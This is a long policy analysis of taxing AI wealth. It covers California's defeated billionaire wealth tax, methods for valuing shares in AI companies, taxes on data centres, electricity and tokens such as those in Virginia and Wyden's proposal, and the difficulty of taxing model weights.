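*Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026) reports that voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8% to 47.2%. Billionaires spent $378 million against it, which was more than ten times what supporters spent but less than 0.5% of what the union hoped to collect. Brin gave over $100 million to the main opposition committee, and his tax bill would probably have exceeded $10 billion. When a tax falls on so few people, each of them has a strong financial reason to fund a campaign against it.

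Money may not have decided the result, since many prominent Democrats opposed the tax. Its 47% support under these conditions suggests that a wealth tax on billionaires could win a statewide vote. But it lost in a heavily Democratic state in a very good year for Democrats, which is less encouraging. In a poll of voters, most of those under 30 said they had supported the tax, while about seven in ten of those 65 or over said they had opposed it.

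In the same election, Californians voted to extend the higher rates on incomes above $371,000 indefinitely, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). This supports the Hoover economists' point about temporary taxes. Voters in Washington and Colorado also backed higher taxes on incomes over $1 million. Many Americans will vote to tax the rich, but income taxes take little from a founder who does not sell shares. Page, Brin, Zuckerberg and Huang pay only about 0.07% of their wealth in California income tax each year.

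The tax never took effect, so there is no evidence of how much the state could have collected. Nobody had to file a return or defend an appraisal, and no court had to decide whether California could tax people who had moved away months before the vote.

### Proposition 42 and the plan for 2028

Billionaires also paid for Proposition 42, a rival measure that voters narrowly approved. It bans new state taxes on the ownership of personal property, including "business interests, intellectual property, and financial assets", but still allows taxes on income and capital gains. It would probably also stop California from introducing a tax on the ownership of model weights. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) puts billionaires' spending on Proposition 42 at $159 million, which may overlap with the $378 million. Supporters advertised the measure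 as protection for pensions, although Proposition 40 would have exempted most pensions.

State legislators cannot override Proposition 42, so only another ballot measure can undo it. It also bars new state taxes that depend on a person's status before the tax takes effect. A future wealth tax therefore could not apply to people based on where they lived before it took effect, unless voters removed that rule too.

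SEIU-UHW says it will try again in 2028 if the legislature does not find money for healthcare. This time billionaires would have two years to prepare. Boll and colleagues roughly estimate the effect of such a warning from a study of state estate taxes, which people can also anticipate. They calculate that a 5% tax announced well in advance could lose 21% of its base to departures. That would reduce their $104 billion revenue estimate to about $82 billion, and the loss would be larger if both Page and Brin had left by then.

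## Can a tax office put a fair value on shares in an AI company?

Because voters rejected Proposition 40, California never had to value anyone's shares. Listed shares would have been easy to value, since they have a public price every trading day. Shares in unlisted companies have no such price, and these companies make up almost half of billionaires' wealth, according to an estimate by Gabriel Zucman cited in *Designing Net Wealth Taxes* (Skar, Traini and colleagues, 2025).

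### Which price counts for a listed share?

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83. The first trade on November 19 was at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The shares closed that day at just over $97 (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*) and at $88.91 on a later day. Under a 5% levy, a founder with 240 million shares would owe $1.34 billion at the opening price, $1.16 billion at the first day's close and $1.07 billion at the later close.

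Norway taxes listed shares at their price on January 1, and Swiss cantons use the last closing price of the year. Both rules are simple, but they make a founder's tax bill depend partly on chance movements in the share price on one day. Averaging the price over a month or two would remove most of that effect. Even without averaging, the error is small compared with the errors in valuing private companies.

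### Why a funding round overstates a founder's stake

A private company's headline valuation is the price of one new share in its latest funding round multiplied by the total number of shares. This treats all the shares as equally valuable, which they rarely are. New investors usually buy preferred shares, which may entitle them to get their money back before founders and employees receive anything. The newest investors often get the best terms, according to Cornerstone Research's *Challenges in the Valuation of VC-Backed Companies* (2022).

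A company's headline valuation can overstate what its founder's shares are worth. Suppose investors pay $50 billion for a tenth of an AI company, valuing it at $500 billion. When the company is sold, they can either keep their tenth of the proceeds or take back their $50 billion before anyone else is paid. The company has an even chance of ending up worth $800 billion or $20 billion. The investors would get $80 billion in the first case and the whole $20 billion in the second, an average of $50 billion, which is what they paid. Everyone else would get $720 billion or nothing, an average of $360 billion. The headline valuation puts their nine-tenths at $450 billion. On that valuation, a founder with 2% of all the shares has $10 billion, but the stake is worth $8 billion. A 5% levy on the $10 billion would be $500 million, or 6.25% of what the stake is worth.

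In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2019) did this sum more carefully for 135 American companies with headline valuations above $1 billion, using the terms in each company's legal filings to value each class of share. Headline prices overstated the value of ordinary shares by 56%, and 65 of the companies were really worth less than $1 billion. Strebulaev said in a Stanford GSB article (2017) that some companies had promised so much to preferred shareholders that their ordinary shares were nearly worthless. If the stake of the founder above were overvalued by the same 56%, it would really be worth $6.4 billion, and the levy would take 7.8% of it.

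But those companies date from before the AI boom. The right to be repaid first matters only if a company does badly, so it is worth little when the company is worth many times what investors put in. It usually disappears when the company lists, because preferred shares convert into ordinary ones. The price set in a funding round can also turn out to be too low. Anthropic's last private investors paid 29% less per share than the public did a few months later.

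### What employees, appraisers and lenders think

Besides the round, tax officials can look at the prices employees get when large private companies let them sell shares to outside investors. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of their stakes at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. This price is for the shares employees own, so it avoids most of the problem with preferred shares. However, the company decides who may buy and how much each person may sell. Only about 1.3% of OpenAI changed hands, and nobody knows what price the rest would have fetched.

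American companies also need appraisals for stock options. Tax law penalises employees whose options let them buy shares for less than they were worth on the grant date, so private companies usually hire an independent appraiser at least once a year. The appraiser values ordinary shares, and a wealth tax would also require valuing these shares. But the company wants a low figure because it makes the options more attractive to staff, and a wealth tax would give its founders another reason to want one. The appraisal is therefore most useful to a tax office as a minimum value for the shares.

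A loan secured on shares gives another minimum value for them. If a bank lends a founder $1 billion and never lends more than a quarter of the collateral's value, it must think the shares are worth at least $4 billion. A founder who wants a low tax value can avoid creating this evidence by not borrowing. Mutual funds also publish values for the private shares they own, though their values for the same share often differ.

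Together, these sources might show that a stake with a headline value of $10 billion is worth between $6 billion and $10 billion. At a tax rate of 5%, the owner and the tax office would still be $200 million apart, which is enough to justify litigation.

### Switzerland taxed founders at investors' prices

Swiss cantons generally treat the price in a funding round as the market value of all the company's shares. *Entlastung von Startups*, a newspaper article by Rohner and Jaag (2016), gives the example of a start-up with share capital of 100,000 francs that issues another 20,000 francs of shares to an investor for 1 million. The founders' old shares are then worth 5 million francs on paper, though the founders have received nothing. Some founders complained that their wealth tax exceeded their whole income.

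In March 2016, Zurich responded by taxing founders on a company's net assets, instead of the prices investors paid, for its first three years. Investors' prices then counted for a third of the value in the fourth year, two-thirds in the fifth and all of it from the sixth. Biotech and medical technology companies could use net assets for two more years. Under the standard schedule, Anthropic, founded in 2021, would have been valued entirely at investors' prices in 2026, when its valuation more than doubled. In November 2016, after more lobbying, Zurich promised to use net assets until a company had representative results (Niederer 2016, *Tax relief for start-up founders in Zurich*).

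Arbeitsgruppe Start-ups' *Bewertung von Jungunternehmen (Start-ups)* (2017), by a group of federal and cantonal tax officials, looked into complaints about how founders had been taxed before that. The four cantons in the group agreed that a funding round could raise a founder's tax, but they knew of no founder it had driven into severe hardship, and no tax court had yet ruled on a start-up's value. Officials could let people pay in instalments, and seven cantons limited the tax for owners with little income. The officials were defending their own practice, but the absence of court cases is decent evidence that most founders found some way to pay. Swiss wealth tax rates are also low, and the same valuations would cause far more trouble with a 5% levy.

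For established companies without a recent share sale, the cantons use a formula. They divide average profit over two or three years by a rate of return that officials choose, double the result, add the company's net assets and divide the total by three. The valuation is very sensitive to the rate. In 2021 the rate rose from 7% to 9.5%, so each franc of profit added 26% less to a company's valuation. The tax office of Kanton Luzern expected the taxable values of profitable companies to fall.

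This method would greatly undervalue an AI laboratory. A company with $40 billion of net assets and no profit would have a taxable value of $13 billion, even if investors had just bought shares at a $500 billion valuation. A founder who owned 2% would owe about $13 million in tax, instead of $500 million at the investors' valuation.

### Norway counts assets and ignores prospects

Norway taxes the owner of an unlisted company on a share of its net assets. The valuation leaves out the staff, the brand, and patents and other intellectual work that the company created itself. Skar and colleagues tested this rule on 7,801 Norwegian companies that were each sold to a single buyer between 2018 and 2021. Half of them had a taxable value below 61% of the sale price, and 15% had one below 3%. About a fifth had a taxable value above the price, though some of these were probably cheap sales to relatives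 that nobody had reported as such.

The researchers also tried approximations of the Swiss formula and of a Danish one, which takes net assets plus an allowance for high past profits. The table covers 3,836 companies without real estate.

| Method | Median taxable value, as a share of sale price | Median in the most overvalued tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian: net assets | 28% | 269% |
| Danish: net assets plus an allowance for high profits | 84% | 1,057% |
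| Swiss: mostly past profits | 83% | 1,436% |

Counting profits makes the typical valuation more accurate but the worst errors much larger. A dentist who works alone may have a very profitable company that is worth little to a buyer, because the dentist's skill does not come with it. Skar and colleagues left out companies less than three years old and those with several classes of shares, so their sample contains few venture-backed start-ups. The formulas would probably do even worse for AI laboratories, whose value depends on future profits.

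A listing would greatly increase a Norwegian founder's tax. While the company with $40 billion of net assets is private, a founder with 2% has a taxable stake of $640 million after Norway's 20% discount and owes about $7 million a year at the top rate of 1.1%. If the company lists at $500 billion, the founder owes $88 million a year with the same discount and rate. A German court would probably object to this difference. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court found that taxing inherited private companies on book values broke the guarantee of equal treatment, much as the old property values had.

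### Votes and discounts

Founders' shares often carry extra votes and have no market of their own. Swiss officials value such shares from the price of the company's traded shares. This is reasonable, since the votes may add little to the price. Alphabet's listed voting and non-voting shares, for example, usually differ in price by only a percent or two. But the rule works badly for Anthropic's Class F share, which carries half of the shareholder vote and would be valued at the price of one ordinary share, or about $89. A wealth tax can only count what somebody would pay for, and it has no good way to count power that comes without any right to money. Proposition 40's presumption that votes in a private company reflect ownership would have replaced a small valuation error with a potentially enormous one.

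Owners also claim discounts because a stake is too small to control the company or too hard to sell. If an owner takes 30% off for lack of control and then 20% off the remainder for difficulty of sale, the taxable value of a $10 billion stake falls to $5.6 billion and the levy falls from $500 million to $280 million.

Some discount is fair when the law or a contract prevents a sale. For income tax, Switzerland takes 6% off the value of employees' listed shares for each year they can't sell them, up to ten years. Founders usually can't sell for about six months after a listing, so the same rule would give them a discount of about 3%.

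The claim that the price would collapse if the founder sold everything is much weaker, because the tax does not require a founder to sell everything. To pay a 5% levy, all seven Anthropic founders together would need to sell about 84 million shares, ignoring any tax on the sale. That is less than a tenth of the number the public bought in the listing. A larger discount for lack of control is also hard to justify, since the market price of a listed share is already the price of a tiny stake.

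### A tax bill without the cash

Even a low valuation can leave a founder short of money. Suppose a Norwegian founder owns 30% of a start-up that raises 500 million kroner. The cash counts as a net asset, so the founder's taxable wealth rises by 120 million kroner after the discount, and the tax is about 1.3 million kroner a year. A founder who earns 1 million kroner a year could not cover that from salary alone. The company could pay a dividend, but its investors put the money in to build a product.

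In a paper opposing a new wealth tax, the German law and accounting firm Rödl & Partner argues that most founders could not pay one and that start-ups would need to raise extra money from investors to cover it. This is plausible for young companies, but much less so for the founders of a $500 billion laboratory, who can usually sell some shares or borrow against them. Even so, the shares that Anthropic's founders sold in the listing raised only about a quarter of what a 5% levy would have cost them.

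The greater danger is that the shares lose their value before the tax is due. During the dot-com boom, thousands of American employees used options to buy shares and kept them. Many owed tax on the paper gain under a parallel set of rules called the alternative minimum tax. When share prices crashed, some owed more than their shares were worth. In 2008 Congress cancelled the remaining unpaid bills.

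The Swiss government sees the same weakness in its wealth tax. The Bundesrat's *Kapital- und Vermögenssteuern stark wachsender KMU senken* (2023) points out that owners pay tax for years on companies that later fail, while very successful investments are taxed more lightly than they would be under an income tax. A fair remedy should therefore raise more from founders whose shares rise and less from those whose shares fall.

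### What happens after a 60% fall

The founder with 2% of a $500 billion company has a stake worth $10 billion and owes $500 million. If the share price falls 60% before the payment date, the stake is worth $4 billion and the bill is 12.5% of it. Selling shares to pay the bill is also taxable, at a federal rate of 23.8%, so the founder must sell $656 million of shares, or 16% of the stake, to cover both taxes.

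The table compares several ways to collect the levy, before any tax on selling shares. Each percentage is a portion of the founder's stake, valued at the new price. For the average, the price changes halfway through the year.

| How the founder pays | Price falls 60% | Price doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Cash, based on one day's price | $500 million (12.5%) | $500 million (2.5%) |
| Cash, based on a year's average price | $350 million (8.75%) | $750 million (3.75%) |
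| Cash three years later, with 5% interest | $579 million (14.5%) | $579 million (2.9%) |
| 5% of the shares | $200 million (5%) | $1 billion (5%) |
| 5% of the money from an eventual sale | $200 million (5%) | $1 billion (5%) |

Averaging helps only if the period continues after the price changes and there are enough prices to average. Anthropic's two funding rounds in early 2026, at $380 billion and $965 billion, average out at $672.5 billion, a valuation at which nobody bought shares. The OECD suggests keeping the value of hard-to-value assets the same for a few years, which saves work on an annual tax. This would be a mistake for AI shares, because the founder would go on paying tax on $10 billion after losing $6 billion of it, while someone whose shares tripled would pay far too little.

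Letting founders defer the tax with interest gives them time to find the cash, but they still bear the whole risk that their shares fall in value. Norway's tax administration lets people postpone payments of at least 30,000 kroner for up to three years, according to its *Defer payment of net wealth tax calculated on business assets*. Temporary schemes in 2016, 2017 and 2022 had required the business to show a loss, as Mjelde, Raa and Johnsen explain in *Norway proposes permanent wealth tax deferral scheme*. Three years is short for an AI company, given that Anthropic took more than five to reach the stock market.

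Payment in shares removes the need for a valuation almost completely. The state takes one share in twenty, and both sides gain or lose with the price afterwards. Officials still need a rough value to decide whether somebody is rich enough to owe the tax. The law must also say whether payment in shares is compulsory. If founders may choose between shares and cash at an official price, they will hand over shares when that price is too high and cash when it is too low, and the state will lose both ways. (A company could instead pay such a levy in newly issued shares, which would spread the cost over all its owners.)

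A tax at sale can do the same without making the state a shareholder. Proposition 40's deferral account would have worked this way for founders of private companies. For an annual wealth tax at rate *w*, the state would wait *n* years and then take 1 − (1 − *w*)ⁿ of the sale price, which is 18.3% at 2% a year for ten years. The founder would keep the other 81.7%, the same as if they had paid the tax in shares every year, whatever the price did in between. The delay costs the state nothing on average, because its unpaid share grows with the company.

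Other versions use the sale price to estimate the shares' value in each earlier year, then charge the missing tax. Skar and colleagues object that a later price is weak evidence of an earlier value, since the business may have changed completely, and that owners could manipulate such a rule. These are good objections to reconstructing old values, but they are weaker against taxing a fixed fraction of the proceeds, although the state would still need some idea of past values if the tax applied only above a threshold.

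The main weakness of a tax at sale is that founders may never sell. They could live on loans, or wait for a friendlier government to abolish the tax. The law would have to treat death, emigration and large loans against the shares as sales. The government would also have to fund its programmes while it waited for the revenue. Switzerland already lets some shareholders choose a tax at sale. Someone who acquires at least 20% of a company can declare the shares business assets, which almost eliminates the wealth tax on them but makes the normally tax-free gain taxable when they sell.

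### AI shares compared with family firms, land and art

Listed AI shares are easier to value than any of the older assets. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest* (2026) reported on the listing, which gave all Anthropic's ordinary shares a public price at once. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion Elon Musk's SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX owns Musk's AI laboratory, xAI, so two of the leading American laboratories now belong to companies with a daily share price.

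Land is the next easiest to value, because officials can compare a plot with its neighbours and its price rarely changes by half within a year. In the Norwegian data, the companies whose taxable values came closest to their sale prices tended to own a lot of real estate. Art is much harder to value because a painting may go fifty years without a sale and has no exact equivalent, so Norway uses the amount the owner has insured it for.

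Just after a funding round, a large private AI laboratory is easier to value than a family firm, because professional investors have just risked billions of dollars on their estimate, while a family firm may never have sold a share to an outsider. But the laboratory's valuation goes out of date much faster, as Anthropic's did between February and May 2026. A government would do better to take a fixed fraction of private AI shares, or of the money from their eventual sale, than to argue about their value in a single year.

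It should also tax private and listed companies in the same way. Under the Norwegian rules, the founder in the earlier example pays more than twelve times as much tax once the company lists. That gives founders a strong reason to keep their companies private, which makes it harder for officials to know what the companies are worth.

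## Can computing power be taxed where it stands?

A government can tax a data centre without working out what any AI company is worth. The building stands on a known plot of land, the owner has invoices for the servers, and a meter records the electricity. One site can cost billions of dollars, so officials can cover a large tax base by checking a few taxpayers. Once a company has built the halls and connected the power lines, it can't move them to a country with lower taxes.

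The chips, which usually account for more than half the cost of an AI data centre, are easier to move. Technicians can unplug them and ship them elsewhere. They also lose most of their value within about five years, and the owner then has to decide where to put the next ones. These can be far from the people who use them, since a customer in New York can use a machine in Brazil. A compute tax, meaning a tax on computing hardware or its use, is therefore hard to avoid on machines that companies have already installed but easier to avoid on those they have yet to buy.

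### Loudoun County's servers

Loudoun County, a Virginia suburb of Washington, probably has the highest concentration of data centres in the world. Every year it taxes the equipment inside them at $4.15 per $100 of assessed value, and land and buildings at $0.805. Data centres now pay 45% of all local taxes there and account for 69% of this year's increase, according to Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026). The county has spent the money on schools and roads and has cut residents' property taxes by about 30% over a decade, as Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) reported.

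The tax revenue from any one set of servers falls quickly. If a company installs $1 billion of servers, and an assessor values them at 50% of the purchase price in the first year and ten percentage points less in each later year, the county collects $20.8 million in the first year and $4.2 million in the fifth. Over five years it collects about $62 million, or 6% of what the servers cost. Its revenue stays steady only if the company replaces the servers or the county approves more data centres. Many residents don't want more. One retired teacher told Marketplace she would pay up to $1,500 a year in extra property tax to stop them.

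In 2023 Loudoun set up a reserve fund with a target of 10% of a year's tax revenue from data centres. Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026* reported that $127.7 million would slightly exceed the target, which implies that data centres were paying the county a little under $1.3 billion a year. The fund could cover the shortfall from a bad forecast, but if this revenue fell by a fifth and stayed there, the fund would make up the difference for only about six months.

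Neighbouring Prince William County raised its tax rate on computer equipment from $1.80 in 2022 to $3.70 for fiscal 2025, as Potomac Local News reported. It then raised the rate to $4.15 and expected another $18 million a year, according to WTOP's *Prince William supervisors near final approval for tax hike on data centers* (2025). Companies still had an estimated 563 megawatts of data centres under construction there at the end of 2025, according to the county's *FY2027 Budget* (2026). This is good evidence that a county can more than double its rate without driving data centres away. But Prince William only caught up with Loudoun, and a county that charged far more than its neighbours might do worse.

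### What Virginia gives up and takes back

Virginia counties tax servers every year, but the state charges no sales tax when qualifying companies buy them. The state legislature's auditors found that this exemption saved data centres an average of $811.5 million a year from fiscal 2021 to 2025. The business it attracted paid $179.4 million a year in state taxes, or 22 cents for each dollar of tax saved (Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026)). But ending the exemption would raise less than $811.5 million a year, because some companies would put their servers in another state.

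The 22 cents also leaves out local taxes. The sales tax in northern Virginia is 6%, so the exemption on $1 billion of servers is worth $60 million, close to the $62 million Loudoun collects from them over five years in the example above. If the company would have come to Loudoun anyway, taxpayers in the rest of Virginia are in effect helping to pay for the low property taxes of one of the richest counties in America. If it came because of the exemption, the state lost no sales tax and the county gained the $62 million.

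Virginia's tax exemption for data centres was worth $1.6 billion by the latest fiscal year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026). The state Senate wanted to end the exemption and the House of Delegates wanted to extend it. They agreed to keep it and to charge data centre operators 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity from July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2028. *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026) calls the charge the first tax of its kind.

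A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours and owes about $9.6 million in tax. If the site cost $4 billion, mostly for chips that last about five years, the tax adds only about 1% to its yearly costs.

Virginia also refunds anything it collects above $600 million a year. Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* gives the example of a year in which the state collects $650 million. It would return $50 million, including $500,000 to a data centre that had paid 1% of the tax. The state reaches the cap when data centres draw an average of about 6.2 gigawatts, and it earns nothing more if the AI industry grows beyond that. Even at the cap, the state recovers less than two-fifths of the revenue it forgoes through the exemption.

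### Chips and training runs

A hardware tax can be a one-time charge at sale or a yearly charge on ownership, like Loudoun's. The seller or importer would file the one-time tax based on the invoice, while the owner files the yearly tax based on assessed value. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) also lists tariffs and export fees on AI chips. A tax at sale would be cheap to collect because a handful of companies sell most of these chips.

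The simplest way to avoid a tax on computing power is to install the chips abroad and use them over the internet. A tax limited to AI chips also has to define them, and manufacturers can design around the definition. When the United States restricted exports of fast chips to China in 2022, Nvidia made a slower version, the A800, just within the limit. A tax on all servers avoids this problem, but it also applies to servers that aren't used for AI, such as those that store hospital records.

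A tax on training computation would apply to the calculations a company runs to produce a model. At an AI policy hackathon, Wale and a co-author proposed one for models above a certain size. The developer would have to file a return, but nothing measures the computation directly, so officials would have to estimate the total from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. A cloud company that rents out the chips knows the hours, but it can't easily tell whether its customer was using them to train a model or to answer users' questions.

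Developers could stay below the threshold by splitting the training into several runs, or do the work abroad and bring the finished model home as a file. They could also train less and let the model compute for longer on each question. Gordon and Patel add that the tax base shrinks as training becomes more efficient. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given model, the tax on that model also halves, though the model may be worth just as much. So far companies have mostly used such savings to train larger models, so the total computation taxed may not fall. But a tax on training is still a poor way to tax AI wealth, because it falls hardest on companies with wasteful methods.

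### Electricity and Wyden's excise

Electricity is much easier to measure. The operator files a return, and officials can check it against the utility's records. But the meter doesn't show how much of the power went to AI. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether electricity for search results counts as AI use if the results later help to train a model. Virginia avoids the question by taxing all of a data centre's power.

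An operator can reduce its electricity tax by using more efficient chips, which also helps everyone else on the grid. If the law covered only utility bills, an operator could avoid the tax entirely by generating its own power. Virginia mostly closed that loophole by also taxing qualifying self-generated power, according to Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026). An operator can still avoid Virginia's tax by building in Ohio, but a federal tax would apply there too. Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals* describes a House bill, sponsored by Oregon Democrat Andrea Salinas, that would charge one cent per kilowatt-hour nationwide. A fifth of the money would go to the Superfund, which pays to clean up polluted land.

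But electricity use is a poor measure of profit. Two data centres that use the same power owe the same tax, even if one earns ten times as much as the other.

Ron Wyden, the top Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, would instead tax data centre operators' gross receipts at a low single-digit percentage rate, according to the committee's Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026). His plan excludes small company IT departments and small local operators that do not sell to the technology giants. For all but the largest companies, it also reduces the tax by the share of a site's assets that dates from before 2024. A data centre with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would pay 20% less.

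A tax on receipts would miss a company that runs its own models in its own data centre, because it sells no computing. Wyden's staff would cover such companies by calculating minimum receipts from costs. For example, officials might count $2 billion for a year's share of the cost of the building and chips, add $500 million for power and staff, and add a 20% profit margin. That gives $3 billion of deemed receipts, on which a 2% tax would be $60 million. The white paper suggests applying this minimum to operators with more than $25 billion of data centre assets, and to sites that sell over half their services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on data centres. Anthropic's leases put it far above that $2 billion threshold, but its landlords would file the tax returns.

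Wyden would also end some federal tax breaks for new data centres, including the rule that lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year. The Real Estate Roundtable's *Roundtable Weekly* objects that this would exclude data centres from rules that apply to other investments. That is true, and Wyden's staff do not really deny it, but they reply that companies spending about $700 billion a year on data centres don't need the help. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) announced draft legislative text for the whole package on October 23.

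### Ten cents per million tokens

A token tax would apply to the use of a model, wherever the chips are. The AI company would file the tax returns, and it already counts tokens to bill business customers. Texas congressman Greg Casar and Michigan politician Mallory McMorrow have called for such a tax (Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026)).

A token is hard to define as a taxable unit. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who runs the American Action Forum, a think tank, asked in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) how anyone would identify one. Each developer chooses how its model splits up text, so the same paragraph may be 100 tokens in one model and 130 in another. A developer could cut its tax by using longer tokens. A business that runs a freely available model on its own computers buys no tokens, so it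 would have to report its own use.

The rate is also easy to get badly wrong. The AI Daily Brief's *Do We Need an AI Tax* describes McMorrow's charge as a fraction of a cent per token. Even a thousandth of a cent per token is $10 per million tokens, which would double the price of a model that sells for that amount. The newsletter also mentions a proposal by Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, for a 10% surcharge on what customers pay for tokens. The table compares this surcharge with a much lower fixed charge of ten cents per million tokens.

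| Price per million tokens | Fixed charge | Fixed charge as a share of the price | 10% surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 10 cents | 1% | $1 |
| $1 | 10 cents | 10% | 10 cents |
| 10 cents | 10 cents | 100% | 1 cent |

The fixed charge barely affects a law firm that uses the most expensive model, but it doubles the cost for a school that chose the cheapest. It also becomes a larger share of the price as AI gets cheaper. If the price falls from $1 to ten cents and customers use ten times as many tokens, the company's sales stay the same. The surcharge then raises the same amount as before, while the fixed charge raises ten times as much, equal to all the company's sales. In practice, customers would give up much of that use before revenue from the charge rose that far. Congress would have to cut the rate every time prices fell, and it usually makes such changes slowly.

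A percentage of sales is the better design, but it misses AI that a company gives away to attract advertising, and it's hard to apply when a company sells AI and office software together for one price. A minimum based on costs, like Wyden's, could deal with both problems.

### Would the data centres go abroad?

*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warns that a compute tax would send investment abroad without slowing AI worldwide. It points out that companies are already looking at sites in Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, also thinks heavy taxation could push American AI development overseas.

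If the 100-megawatt site in Virginia earned $1.2 billion a year, opening it one month late would cost $100 million in revenue, more than the site would pay in ten years of the state's electricity tax. A company will therefore accept a small tax to get power and permits sooner. ITIF attributes the interest in foreign sites to general resistance from American policymakers, so that interest is weak evidence about the effect of a small tax. But a heavy tax, making up 20% of a site's costs, would be a good reason to build in Mexico.

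Virginia's politicians made a similar calculation. The industry had long protected its exemption by threatening to leave, as E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* reported, but the threat lost force once other states considered restrictions or bans. Minnesota, for example, has ended its sales tax exemption for data centres' electricity, according to AI Now Institute's *Repeal or Limit Corporate Tax Exemptions*. As more places end such exemptions, companies gain less by moving.

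Existing sites abroad are a harder problem, because a company can send them work without building anything, and users will hardly notice the extra tenth of a second it takes to send a question to another continent. Virginia's tax can't apply to that work, but a token tax or a sales tax can if it covers customers in the taxing country, wherever the machine is. These are also the only taxes discussed here that would raise much in a country with few data centres. Wyden's staff have left foreign data centres for later, but they would require American customers to withhold tax from payments to any data centre in orbit that is claimed to be foreign.

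### Slowing AI or raising money

Michel's *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* quotes Simon Johnson, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, describing taxing compute as "a sensible policy lever" for slowing automation. Andrew Yang, the former presidential candidate, favors such a tax because, he argues, the biggest AI companies pay too little tax for the wealth they are gaining. He wants the revenue to go directly to ordinary people (PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026)).

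These two aims need different rates, which is Gordon and Patel's main objection to AI taxes in general. A tax that sharply reduces AI use also shrinks its own base, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI. Gordon and Patel overstate the conflict somewhat, since tobacco taxes reduce smoking and still raise billions. But Virginia's tax, at about 1% of costs, is far too low to protect many jobs. Johnson would need a much higher rate, which would make the warnings about companies moving abroad much more convincing.

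Restrepo also objects that a compute tax is too blunt. It raises the cost of drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection as well as of replacing office workers. This hardly matters at a low rate, but it would at a high one, and exempting useful work would require officials to determine what each chip was doing. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford suggests looking first at the existing tax system, because a company that replaces workers with machines pays less total tax, including payroll tax. Changing that would address Johnson's concern more directly than taxing all computing.

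ITIF doubts that the government will need the money. It calculates that wages' share of national income, about 57%, would have to fall by five percentage points in one year before tax revenue fell, and says the share has declined by only about 0.1% a year over 73 years. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects revenue to collapse next year, but not to Yang, who wants to share AI wealth whether or not other revenue falls. The 73-year record also reflects machines that could do only a few jobs each, so it may not show how AI will affect wages.

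### How much reaches the owners?

Wyden's staff expect the largest companies to bear most of the excise. Those companies would file most of the returns, but their customers could end up paying the tax. After Virginia passed its tax, the law firm Williams Mullen advised both owners and customers of data centres to check how it might affect their contracts. A cloud company could add the tax to an AI laboratory's rent, and the laboratory could pass it on as it would a token tax.

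Owners bear more of the tax when it is new and unexpected. A company with $4 billion of installed chips will keep them running as long as customers pay more than the cost of power and staff, so it can't easily threaten to withdraw them. If chips are scarce, the price of computing already depends on what customers will pay, so the tax comes mostly out of profit. But the company will buy fewer chips next time if it expects to earn less from them, which makes computing scarcer and raises its price. Since chips last only about five years, owners may not bear most of the tax for long.

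Even the part of a compute tax that owners bear is spread across all of them. If Anthropic and its suppliers paid $10 billion in tax on the computing behind its models, and customers bore 70% of it, shareholders would lose $3 billion. If all of that loss fell on Anthropic's shareholders, its seven founders, who own about 9% of the company, would lose roughly $270 million. A 2% wealth tax would take ten times as much from the founders and nothing from customers. The compute tax would also fall on shareholders who pay little or no tax on their shares, including pension savers.

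## Can model weights, or the profits they earn, be taxed?

The chips in a data centre earn little without a model to run on them, so a government might prefer to tax the model. Faivre and Cen note that AI is harder to tax than physical machines because it is intangible, mobile and built into many services. Model weights are an extreme case. A model consisting of a trillion numbers takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive that costs a few hundred dollars. Its owner can send a copy abroad in about an hour and keep using the original.

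To tax weights each year, officials would have to assign them to a country, but a company that serves customers from data centres in ten countries may keep a copy in each. Officials would also have to value the weights with few sale prices to go by. AI companies rarely sell the weights of their best models. They sell access instead, while developers that publish their weights mostly give them away. Training costs are a poor substitute for a price. If a laboratory spends $1 billion on a model that earns $20 billion, a 1% tax comes to $10 million based on the cost and $200 million based on the earnings. A tax based on cost would also charge $10 million to a laboratory that spent $1 billion on a model hardly anyone uses because a rival released a better one.

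Even successful models lose ground to rivals quickly, so an assessment of their value made in January could be badly wrong by September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to a period when its models compared less well with rivals'.

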